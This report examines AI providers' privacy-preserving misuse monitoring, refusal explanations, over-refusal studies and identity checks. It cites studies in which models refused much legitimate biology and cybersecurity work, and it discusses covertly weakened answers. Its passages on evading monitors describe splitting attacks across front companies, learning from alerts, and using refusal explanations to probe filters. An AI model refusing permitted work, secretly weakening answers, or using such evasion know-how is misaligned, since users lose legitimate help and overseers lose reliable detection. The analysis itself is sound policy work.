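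Anthropic's software then analyses "a rolling window of traffic" for signs of serious misuse, including stolen or leaked customer credentials and attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. In August, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reported that the retention period would remain 30 days.

If the software detects a possible threat, it creates an alert file, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The file contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can collect it from storage or have it sent to the software that tracks the customer's other security alerts. Anthropic agrees that a person should review flags to confirm misuse and clear false positives, but that person can now be one of the customer's employees.

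Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not use the data to train models or classifiers. This is stricter than its June promise, which did not rule out training safety classifiers. The drawback is that Anthropic cannot use a false flag at one bank to improve the classifier for others.

Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer may not have all of them. An employee who knows only that their company uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards therefore cannot tell whether people at Anthropic may read flagged chats.

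The protections also limit what customers can do. Anthropic does not charge for them and says they do not change the model's behaviour, but its documentation lists features that stop working under the new form of ZDR. The batch service, which processes many requests together, does not accept new work, and the hosted service for AI agents does not run sessions. Customers who use their own key with one of the most capable models also lose structured outputs, which make the model answer in a fixed format. OpenAI's ZDR likewise excludes batches, stored files and custom-trained models. A hospital that wanted to sort 100,000 discharge letters overnight would have to send them individually or use a less protected arrangement.

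When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment, so customers have to trust Amazon or Google instead of Anthropic. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, eligible customers get zero data retention on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 until 31 December 2026. Amazon retains all other customers' traffic on these models for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models, Amazon keeps only flagged traffic.

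| | Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Rolling out in phases since 22 September 2026 | Public beta by 25 November 2026 |
| What goes into storage | Exchanges that a classifier refers, plus a sample | Prompts and responses across a rolling window |
| Where | Customer's storage at Amazon or Microsoft | Customer's storage at Amazon or Google, with Microsoft's service to follow |
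| For how long | 30 days | 30 days, according to the August plan |
| Customer's own key | Optional | Optional |
| What the provider's staff see | Category and severity of the alert | No conversation content, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
| What the customer gets | A full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or responses |
| Who investigates first | The customer | The customer |
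| Confidential computing or attestation in the announcement | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### How much each system can detect

The two companies have made different choices about how much to store, and each choice has a drawback. Suppose an attack takes 40 requests, most of which look harmless, and each has an independent 6% chance of entering OpenAI's record, because either the classifier refers it or the sample includes it. There is then an 8% chance that the record contains none of them and about a 30% chance that it contains no more than one. With no more than one stored request, the software would have nothing to link, whereas a system that stores everything would have all 40.

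These numbers are invented, and a customer should ask for the real ones because so much depends on them. The smaller record is much better for privacy. If 1% of harmless traffic entered it, a hospital that sent a million requests a month would hold about 10,000 records instead of a million. OpenAI could improve its chances by keeping classifier scores for the exchanges left out of the record, but it would still have no text from them to re-examine when its investigators learned of a new technique.

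Separate storage may also make it harder to link an attacker's accounts when they belong to different companies. If the attacker divides the work among three front companies, each has its own storage and keys. To connect them, the provider would have to compare the alerts, which contain little information, or let its software open all three companies' records at once. Neither announcement explains whether the software does this.

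Industry analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research thinks the approach is feasible because security teams have worked with indirect signals for a generation. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report on OpenAI's system, he says verification is the hard part. He also points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

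Both companies' cases are weakest on verification. Neither announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alert rate. Before either system rolled out, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted that neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the specific criteria it uses to classify something as a cyberattack or as unsafe. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its documentation now cites one, but a company's own account of its design cannot replace an outside test.

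Such a test would not be hard to design. Outside testers could run the same 100 disguised campaigns twice, once on accounts with an ordinary log that investigators can read and once on accounts under the new system. If investigators caught 80 with the log and the new system caught 75, privacy would mean missing five more campaigns in every hundred. Many people would accept that for fraud, but fewer would for biological weapons. If the new system caught only 30, Anthropic would have been right in June to insist on keeping the data itself.

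### What the promise leaves out

Both systems restrict what people can read, but software still processes every conversation, and the provider wrote or controls the software that decides what counts as suspicious. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that "Our employees can't see it" does not mean the company's systems can't.

This matters less than it may seem if the main fear is of embarrassment or a leak, since a classifier will not repeat the content to other people, but it matters more if the fear is of what the company, or a government that pressures it, might look for next. A provider could add a new category of alert with a software update, and the customer might not notice. Publishing the list of categories, with a dated record of every change, would tell attackers very little, since they already know that providers look for cyberattacks. With attestation,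 customers could also confirm that the code had not changed between published versions.

European law does not exempt automated reading either. Scanning personal data is processing under the GDPR, whether or not a person sees the result, and encrypted text about an identifiable patient is still personal data. The scan therefore needs a legal basis, and scanning health data also requires a specific exception to the ban on using it. The new systems help with the balancing test because they greatly reduce the number of people who could misuse the text.

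OpenAI makes an explicit exception for images that may show child sexual abuse. Its staff still review the images that its classifier flags, as they do under ordinary ZDR. Reporting a family or a hospital to the authorities would be hard to justify if nobody had checked the picture first. But the classifier could also flag patients' photographs from a paediatric clinic that uses the model to assess rashes, and OpenAI's staff would then see some of the clinic's most sensitive images.

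Anthropic's documentation contains a broader exception, under a heading about retention "regardless of arrangement", that the company may keep flagged chats for its usual two years even with ZDR. Because the same page calls the new system "EFS ZDR", the exception, read literally, would let Anthropic keep the conversations that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is supposed to leave with the customer. But in Pogorelec's account of the beta, Anthropic keeps no copies. The clause may be left over from the older form of ZDR, but a bank's lawyers would want the contract to confirm that it doesn't apply to the new system.

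### When the customer is the suspect

Both companies leave the first investigation to the customer, which works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief steals a retailer's access key and uses it to attack someone else, the alert goes to the retailer, which can cancel the key. The retailer also knows which requests its own staff sent, so Anthropic does not have to read those requests to tell them apart from the thief's.

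Sending alerts to the customer works badly when the customer is the attacker. The state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 told Claude that its members worked for legitimate security companies. If such a group set up a company and qualified for one of the new systems, the alert would go to the attackers. They would learn that the software had detected them and roughly how, and could adjust their next attempt.

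A dishonest administrator inside an honest company causes the same problem. A large bank can send alerts to a team that does not control the AI accounts, so that nobody investigates themselves. But at a company of 30 people, one person may manage the accounts, the storage, the keys and the alerts.

OpenAI can partly address this because it also receives the category and severity. It can suspend a customer after repeated severe alerts, whatever the customer says about them. It also keeps the index, so it could notice if a record disappeared before its 30 days were up. It can also switch the customer to Safety Retention, which lets its staff read flagged content, but the switch requires written notice, and an attacker who received that notice would stop.

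Anthropic's announcement describes flags that go to the customer and mentions no report to Anthropic. The company still screens each request as it arrives, which should stop the most obvious misuse. To detect a slow attack by the customer, Anthropic would need either its own signal or the power to keep flagged chats. The unclear exception in its documentation might let it keep them, which would make the privacy promise weaker than advertised. Without either, Anthropic would have to rely on the customer to report its own misuse.

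The best defence of both designs is that customers have to qualify for them. A provider has less to fear from a company whose identity it has checked and with which it has signed a contract than from anyone who can pay by credit card. Most of the customers Anthropic consulted were large and heavily regulated. They included members of a group for systemically important banks, eight of which helped define who would hold the data and when a person could look at it. Such companies answer to auditors and regulators and have a great deal to lose. The argument weakens as providers extend the systems to smaller firms, which also need confidentiality.

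### Oversight by the employer

When Anthropic or OpenAI reviews a flagged chat, the reader is a stranger with no power over the user's job, but when the customer reviews it, the reader works for the user's employer. A nurse who uses the hospital's AI tool to ask about her own depression, or for help with a complaint about her manager, might well prefer a reviewer at the AI company to one at the hospital.

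Employers could often see such chats already. A business that builds its own tool on a model can save whatever passes through it, and Anthropic gives organisations access to records of their staff's use of its products. But some companies chose ZDR so that no record would exist. OpenAI's new system reduces the data OpenAI holds by requiring customers to store the exchanges themselves. Convective points out that a customer now holds up to 30 days of encrypted exchanges, which its access rules and retention policy have to cover.

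It is not entirely clear whether the employer can open these records. Anthropic's documentation calls what it sends to the customer's storage "Sealed Safety Data", which suggests the customer may not be able to browse it freely. But Stripe says in Anthropic's announcement that conversation logs will stay in its own Amazon environment, with "access and review governed by Stripe's security controls". Even if an employer could not open the sealed records, an alert would give it a reason to search its other logs.

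Anthropic reports that companies have long monitored their staff for insider risk, meaning harm by people who have legitimate access, and now want help monitoring AI agents. This is reasonable, since an agent with a programmer's permissions can do a lot of damage. But the agent works from the programmer's instructions, so monitoring the agent also means monitoring the programmer. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights opposed continuous surveillance at work for similar reasons.

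A false alert could also do more harm at work than at the provider. Suppose a Safety Case reports that a junior developer may have tried to build a hacking tool, when she was actually fixing a security flaw her team leader had assigned her. To protect her privacy, the file leaves out her prompts, which would be her best evidence. Her managers therefore learn of the accusation before they know what she wrote, and if the company kept no other log, they may never find out.

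Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now has to provide the staff to review alerts. A bank can hire trained investigators, but a small clinic may give the job to its office manager, who knows everybody involved and has no experience with investigations.

The companies could reply that employment law, not an AI provider, should govern what employers do. It partly does in Europe, where the GDPR requires employers to tell staff that they process their data and to justify it, and where German works councils have a say in technology that can monitor employees. American workers usually have much less protection. Providers already set conditions for using these systems, and they could also require employers to tell employees about the monitoring, keep the records from their direct managers, and bar anyone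 from using them to judge performance. Neither announcement mentions any right for the person whose conversation the software flagged.

The same problem affects a business customer's clients. If a patient triggers an alert while using a hospital's chatbot, the hospital investigates someone who depends on it for treatment.

### Encrypted consumer chat

Neither system covers people who use a chatbot through a personal account. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had designed Private Safety Processing for eligible business customers, and Anthropic's documentation excludes its consumer plans from zero data retention.

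Technology is not the main obstacle to private processing for consumers. In 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone sends a request only to sealed servers that can prove they are running software Apple has published for inspection, and the servers delete the data after answering. In 2025, Meta announced a similar design for AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries. Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the messaging app Signal, used confidential computing and attestation to build a general chatbot called Confer. Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss encrypted email company Proton, takes a simpler approach. It encrypts saved chats so that Proton cannot read them, but Proton's servers must still handle the text while the model answers.

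Apple's and Meta's designs offer stronger technical guarantees than any that OpenAI or Anthropic has announced for business customers, but they solve an easier problem. Their servers delete each request as soon as they have answered it, which leaves no records to search for patterns across requests. That is sensible for summarising messages but harder to defend for a model that could help run a cyberattack over several weeks.

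In November 2025, while fighting The New York Times in court over access to users' chats, OpenAI announced that its long-term plans included client-side encryption for ChatGPT. Messages would be encrypted on the user's own device, with the aim of making private conversations inaccessible to anyone else, including OpenAI. In the same statement, OpenAI said it would build fully automated systems to detect safety problems, and that a small team of human reviewers could still see serious misuse, such as a threat to someone's life.

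It is difficult to keep conversations unreadable to OpenAI while letting its reviewers see threats to someone's life. The model has to read messages to answer them, so encryption on the device can protect the saved history but not a conversation in progress. OpenAI would need sealed hardware to protect the live conversation. For reviewers to see a threat, the system must be able to unlock a conversation without the user's agreement. Everyone else's privacy would then depend on what triggers the unlocking and who can change the trigger.

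OpenAI also could not copy its business system for personal accounts, because it can usually send a business customer's alert to someone other than the suspect, whereas the only customer on a personal account is the user. An attacker would soon destroy a record stored on their own laptop under their own key.

A consumer version would therefore probably keep the encrypted log on the provider's servers and release the key only to monitoring software that had passed attestation. The software could report a category and severity, as it does for businesses, and unlock the text for a reviewer only after several serious alerts. Apple designed a similar system in 2021 to detect known child abuse images in photos that people uploaded to its cloud service. The cryptography would have prevented Apple from examining any matches until an account had about 30. Apple abandoned the plan the following year,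 after critics warned that governments could force it to search for other kinds of images.

That objection applies at least as strongly to chats, because an image is checked against known files, while a description of suspicious conversation can be stretched to cover almost anything. But providers already scan consumers' chats, and their staff can already read the ones the software flags, so a sealed system with published categories would be an improvement. It would also matter for the GDPR's necessity test, because if OpenAI or Anthropic can show that sealed monitoring works for banks, a European regulator could reasonably ask why the company still needs readable logs of everyone else's chats.

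## Refusals and the right to an explanation

Users rarely see a provider store or score a chat, but they usually notice a refusal. A refusal is also the easiest safety measure to explain, since the user is already waiting for a reply. But providers often say little about why they refused, and some refusals are hard to notice.

### Four ways to decline

A model can decline openly or give a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put protein-design questions to 19 models. About 53% of the replies were full answers, 16% were partial answers with caveats and 30% were refusals. Nine of the 18 frontier models tended to hedge but still help with the most sensitive questions, which a count of refusals alone would miss.

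A separate classifier can block a request before the model answers, or cut the answer off partway. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, written for programmers, distinguishes these blocks from refusals by the model. The customer's software receives the same "refusal" signal for both, but an extra field identifies the classifier that blocked the request or answer.

The provider can also pass the request to a less capable model. The user then gets an answer, which may be good, but from a model they did not choose.

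A model that refuses a request can give a reason in its own words, although that reason may not match what caused the refusal. A classifier only produces a score, so somebody has to write the refusal message in advance, and everyone it blocks gets much the same text. Weidener and colleagues counted 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's models and found that 99.8% fell under the same reason, safety policy, which they took as a sign that the models were using a few stock messages.

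### What Anthropic tells Fable users

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it switched users who asked about sensitive matters in cybersecurity or biology to an older model and showed them a notice. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable still answered requests for help with developing frontier AI, but that Anthropic deliberately weakened these answers without telling users. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

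After an outcry, Anthropic dropped the secrecy. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it wrote in an apology that the programmer Willison quotes on his blog. These requests would now visibly switch to Claude Opus 4.8, and business customers' software would receive a reason.

A visible switch between models can still baffle users. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a customer whose programming sessions changed models on the first turn, including one where he had typed only "hello!". He described the switch as silent.

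Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives its current rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Requests about offensive hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8. Many dual-use biology requests, which could serve either research or an attack, go to Opus 5, as do a few kinds of AI development work. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning rather than sending them to another model.

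When Anthropic's own apps switch models, the user sees a notice of the change and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A block then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

The page lists the sensitive topics in general terms, but Anthropic does not promise to tell users which part of their conversation caused the block. This matters because the filters check everything the model reads, including stored memories, uploaded files and web search results. A user can therefore trigger a block with text they did not write or notice.

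A business customer's software gets no automatic switch unless the customer sets one up. The software receives the filter's category, and the customer decides what its staff or clients see. A hospital, for example, could tell its nurses the reason or show them an unexplained error.

To deter coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before giving any output, including those caught by the biology filter. It says the filters that trigger these charges have its lowest false positive rates, but gives no figures. Anthropic may therefore charge a biologist for a request that the filter wrongly blocked.

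There were many such mistakes in the first weeks, and Anthropic had expected them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The company judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that building a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, it retrained the filter on more detailed rules, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests.

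According to Anthropic, the new filter still generally catches harmful requests and dual-use research. If so, the company now considers most of the requests that the old filter diverted acceptable. Anthropic still blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless. Someone who asked about her blood test in July would have been reassured to learn that Anthropic was blocking nearly the whole subject and that nothing in her question looked dangerous, but a notice that the model had changed would not have told her this.

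### What models should say when they decline

In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to be open about declining. Under the constitution, it is dishonest to give a watered-down answer while pretending it is a full one. Claude does not always have to give its reasons, but by default it should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere.

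Anthropic weakened Fable's answers from outside the model without telling users. If Claude had decided to weaken them secretly, it would have broken this rule, which Anthropic had given it.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that secretly held back would not be truthful about what it does. But a model could truthfully say only that it can't help, so this value alone does not entitle the user to a reason.

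OpenAI has long published its general grounds for refusing. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said the February 2025 version was meant to cover all of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He notes that the model should ask for clarification or offer safer alternatives where needed. That could help a wrongly refused user more than an explanation would, because she might get what she needs.

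Both documents guide the model but not the filters that run beside it. A company that wants to be equally honest about its filters has to write honest notices for them.

### Whether the law reaches a refusal

The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is not binding, and a single refusal to answer a question seldom affects anyone seriously enough for the Blueprint's principle on explanations to apply.

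Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is binding but narrow. It lets a person ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system on the Act's list, which covers uses such as recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

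A general chatbot that declines to answer is not on that list. But suppose a school used one to mark exams, and a filter blocked a pupil's essay on terrorism, leaving her with no mark. She might have a claim against the school under Article 86, because the duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system. The school could explain only as much as the provider had told it.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR is more promising because it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. This right applies mainly to decisions under Article 22. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes these as decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) reads Article 22 broadly. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, it held that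 a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

A filter's block meets the first condition because no person is involved. It will usually fail the second, since someone refused by one chatbot can ask another or consult a book. A toxicologist whose employer provides only one AI tool, which blocks her work every day, would have a better argument that the second condition is met. Her case would be stronger still if the provider had made the filter stricter because of her past flags, since the block would then depend on an assessment of her as well as of her question.

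In February 2025, the CJEU decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* what such an explanation must contain. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, refused to explain it fully, claiming a trade secret. The information it did give her made little sense, because the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

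The CJEU recognised a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the mathematical formula disclosed, but the CJEU held that a formula alone would not be intelligible enough. It suggested the company could instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

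The company could not rely on trade secrecy alone to refuse an explanation. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow this.

An AI provider could use the same procedure for the detailed rules of a filter. A regulator could examine the rules in confidence, check that they matched what the provider had told the user, and decide whether she should learn more. However, the kind of explanation the court suggested for credit scoring would be risky for a weapons filter. A customer who learns that a smaller debt would have changed her score can pay off the debt, but telling a user which change to a blocked request would have let it through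 shows her how to get past the filter. The court offered this as one possible explanation, so a provider could choose another.

The ruling may also help users whose refusals are too minor for Article 22. The CJEU distinguished the explanation of a decision from access to the data itself, including a profile that a company has created. A user could therefore use the ordinary right of access to request the safety scores linked to her account. She would learn that a filter had flagged her, and perhaps how strongly, but not necessarily why.

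### How often refusals are wrong

Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence designed their test to separate the subject of a question from the task. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts. Each set asked for the same kind of protein-design work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as tuberculosis, and one from a more tightly controlled pathogen or a toxin. They gave each model all 141 prompts five times and used other AI models to classify the answers.

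| Model | Refused: harmless human protein | Refused: dangerous pathogen | Refused: controlled pathogen or toxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |

Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.6. It was no improvement on the most sensitive group, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of it. GPT-5.5 refused requests involving harmless proteins slightly more often than those involving proteins from dangerous pathogens, which is hard to justify on any view of the risk.

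The prompts in the last column also described legitimate research, so a low figure there does not show that a model is unsafe. The researchers tested safety separately with 15 openly harmful requests. The two Claude models, GPT-5.5 and Grok refused every one, and Gemini refused 96%. Gemini's results suggest that a model can reject obvious misuse without turning away many scientists, but they do not show that it would catch a harmful request disguised as research, the danger Anthropic cites as its reason for a broad filter.

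Refusals also varied with the task. Anthropic's models refused 10% of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure, but 84% of those to design an enzyme. Designing a protein is closer to making one, so the higher rate makes some sense, but it would still frustrate a researcher working on a harmless human enzyme. All of these models have since been replaced, and protein design is much more specialised than most biology questions.

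*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 real requests from a cybersecurity contest in which American students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests to strengthen a system's defences and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but none to read system logs. They also refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

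Models refused students who said they were authorised to do the work more often than those who did not (21.8% against 11.6%). This may be partly because students mentioned authorisation more often when the task was sensitive, but a further test with reworded requests suggested that the statement itself was partly responsible. A model can't verify a claim of authority from the text alone, which is a strong argument for checking credentials outside the conversation.

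Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024 and counted vague advice as a refusal, as well as outright denials. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of how often current models refuse defenders, but it is still difficult to judge intent when attackers and defenders use the same vocabulary.

There is less evidence on whether models refuse some groups of people more than others. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 small and medium-sized open models 15 personas that differed by race, gender, religion or disability. The models then performed three classification tasks in nine wordings. On average, they wrongly refused 14.7% of the time when judging whether a text was offensive, compared with 1.4% for a plain logic task.

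Averaged across models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% for a Black persona, 12.3% for a white one, 8.3% for a Muslim one and 5.6% for a Christian one. But the choice of model and task mattered more than the persona, and personas had less effect on more capable models. The models were also instructed to adopt the persona's viewpoint, and refusing to speak as a Black person is not the same as refusing to help a Black user. The study did not measure how models treat real users, but it gives reason to check for unequal treatment.

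Some models have also declined harmless prompts merely because they mentioned a religion or ethnicity, according to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026). People who want to discuss their own community are likely to mention it more often than others do, so a filter that reacts to such words could burden one group more even if it has no information about the user.

### The argument over reasons

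The safety objection to explaining refusals is that explanations can help attackers get around the filter. A rejected loan applicant may apply once or twice more, but an attacker can send hundreds of requests and compare the results. Each precise reason would help the attacker work out what the filter blocks. On this view, hiding a refusal is even better than giving a vague notice, because an attacker who doesn't realize an answer has been weakened won't know to try again.

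The objection is much stronger for precise reasons than for general ones. Information theory measures how much a message tells someone by how surprising it is. A message that its reader expected with probability *p* carries

information = −log₂ *p* bits

where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Suppose that someone seeking help with a pathogen is 95% sure that the biology filter blocked the request. Naming that filter gives this person only 0.07 bits. A teacher who would have put the chance at 5% gets 4.3 bits, about 60 times as much. These probabilities are invented, but in general a broad category tells most to those who had no idea that they were near a forbidden subject.

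The exact phrase or threshold that caused the block is different, because the attacker doesn't already know it. The formula also doesn't account for what people do with the information, and the harm from a single successful attack could outweigh the convenience to many teachers.

Defenders of explanations reply that secrecy also hides the provider's mistakes. Anthropic asks users to report wrongful blocks, and ClaudeDevs, in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, says these reports help it adjust its filters, but users can't report a block they don't know about. Secretly weakening an answer can also be dangerous, since an engineer may build something based on it. Dun & Bradstreet's customer could contest her assessment partly because the score she had received contradicted the result.

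Anthropic's own choices support this reply. At launch, it announced the switches for biology and cybersecurity, where it feared mass casualties or large attacks, and hid only those for AI development. If it could be open about the biology filter, it is hard to see why it had to hide the one for AI development. A provider that wants to hide refusals should at least have evidence that an ordinary notice has helped attackers.

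A wrongly blocked researcher has little recourse even if she is told about the block. Anthropic offers a feedback button for its apps and an appeal form for requests sent by customers' software, but a report that leads to a better filter weeks later doesn't help someone with an urgent deadline. The practical remedy is often vetted access, under which a provider relaxes its filters for people whose work it has checked.

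### A teacher's blocked question

Suppose a biology teacher asks Fable for ten quiz questions on how cells make proteins. She uploads her lesson notes, which include an old newspaper article about a poisoning with ricin, a toxin that stops cells from making proteins. The article triggers the biology filter. Anthropic says educational questions should now cause far fewer switches, but some harmless questions still fall within its safety margin.

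In Anthropic's app, Opus 5 would answer instead, and its quiz would probably be just as good. Her school's own software might show an error if nobody had set up a replacement model. In either case, the provider could tell her nothing, the complete rule, or something in between.

| Explanation | What the teacher gets | What a bad actor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Silence: a weaker answer with no notice | A worse quiz, perhaps with mistakes that she blames on the model | No sign that the filter worked |
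| Notice: "A safety filter switched this request to another model" | She knows that it happened and can report it, but not what to change | Confirmation of the block |
| Category: "The biology filter flagged this request" | A reason that she can recognise as a mistake and contest | Little beyond the general topic they already knew |
| Source: "The biology filter flagged your uploaded file" | She can remove the article and try again | Some help in narrowing down what the filter reacts to |
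| Full rule: the filter's detailed instructions, score and threshold | More than she needs, and probably hard to understand | A detailed guide to the filter's limits |

Silence is the worst option for the teacher and would be hard to defend for an ordinary request. The notice is much better, but she would probably reword her question about proteins, even though nothing was wrong with it, and see the filter block it again.

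Disclosing the category adds little risk because Anthropic already publishes its list of sensitive topics and gives the category to customers' software, so every user should be told at least that much. Whether to name the source is harder to decide. It would help the teacher most, since she has no other way to discover that the article caused the problem, but it would also help someone testing one document after another. A provider could name the file without quoting the passage, and stop naming files for accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter. That would sometimes deny the explanation to a toxicologist, who would then need a person to review her case.

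The teacher does not need to see the full rule, but a regulator or independent auditor does. They need both the rule and the blocked requests to check whether the filter is as precise as the company claims.

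## Identity checks, account bans and the right to a human decision

If a filter keeps blocking the work of biologists or security testers, they can sometimes get the filter relaxed by proving who they are. Providers also check identity to prevent abuse, and they estimate age to decide which version of a chatbot someone gets. Providers use these checks to assess the person as well as the message, so a mistake can affect later conversations too.

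### Vetted access and withheld models

OpenAI vets people who do cybersecurity work through a programme now called Daybreak Access. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) argues that powerful tools should reach defenders broadly, but that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". An individual applicant needs a paid plan, stricter login settings and a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that applicants go through a government ID check and a "know your customer" check like those banks use.

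In return, according to OpenAI, the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, while Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has the higher tier, Daybreak Red. An organisation that wants GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, needs separate approval and must connect from approved internet addresses. If it has zero data retention (ZDR), it must also set up Private Safety Processing. OpenAI therefore requires more identification, and sometimes more monitoring, as it relaxes its refusals.

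Requiring the physical key is sensible because attackers often use stolen accounts, and a thief can copy a password but not the secret stored inside the key.

Applicants whom OpenAI turns down have little recourse, because support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. When OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue users, apologised, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. That was reasonable if the fault had let people in without a proper check, but it meant legitimate security testers had to go through verification twice because of OpenAI's error.

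OpenAI announced a similar special access programme for life-science research alongside GPT-5 in August 2025. It offered trusted customers a less restricted version of the model.

A provider that does not trust its filters can also withhold a model from nearly everyone, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Withholding a model requires no data from the people it excludes, and nobody loses an account. But it shuts out students and small clinics along with attackers, and any partners the provider exempts are likely to be large organisations.

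### Guessing a user's age

ChatGPT predicts a person's age from signals such as the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use the service, and how long the account has existed. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a new prediction can move someone into the teen version even if they gave an adult's date of birth when they signed up. The account stays open, but the model avoids subjects such as graphic violence and romantic roleplay.

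If OpenAI moves an adult by mistake, that person gets an email and can correct the error through Persona, an outside identity company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes them within seven days and tells OpenAI only the person's date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age.

This design is fairly careful, since OpenAI has the chats but never sees the passport. Adults mistaken for teenagers still have to hand over more personal data to correct OpenAI's mistake, which TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* identifies as the main complaint. Those who would rather not send anyone a picture of their face can keep using the teen version, but users in Italy have 60 days to complete age verification before OpenAI disables their accounts.

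The two methods are hard to compare on privacy. A passport is more sensitive than a record of when someone logs in, but OpenAI checks it only once, whereas the prediction involves continually analysing what people talk about. Someone who discusses her divorce with ChatGPT might reasonably prefer showing a passport once.

Anthropic also uses Persona, but under different terms. *Identity verification on Claude* says that Anthropic asks some users for an ID, and possibly a selfie, when they want certain capabilities or as part of routine checks. Persona stores the images, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's system, for instance when it reviews an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on them.

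Anthropic says it asks for the minimum it needs, but it rejects digital IDs and accepts only physical ones. Some digital IDs can prove the holder is over 18 without revealing a name or birthday, and the European Commission has published a design for an app that does this. Such an app could replace the passport for age checks. It would be less useful for vetting security testers, because a provider that relaxes its weapons or hacking filters for a tester needs to know who the tester is.

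### What a provider gains by knowing its users

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), calls ID checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one. He wants the company to "treat our adult users like adults", for example by helping a novelist write about a suicide, and it can do so more safely if it knows which users are children.

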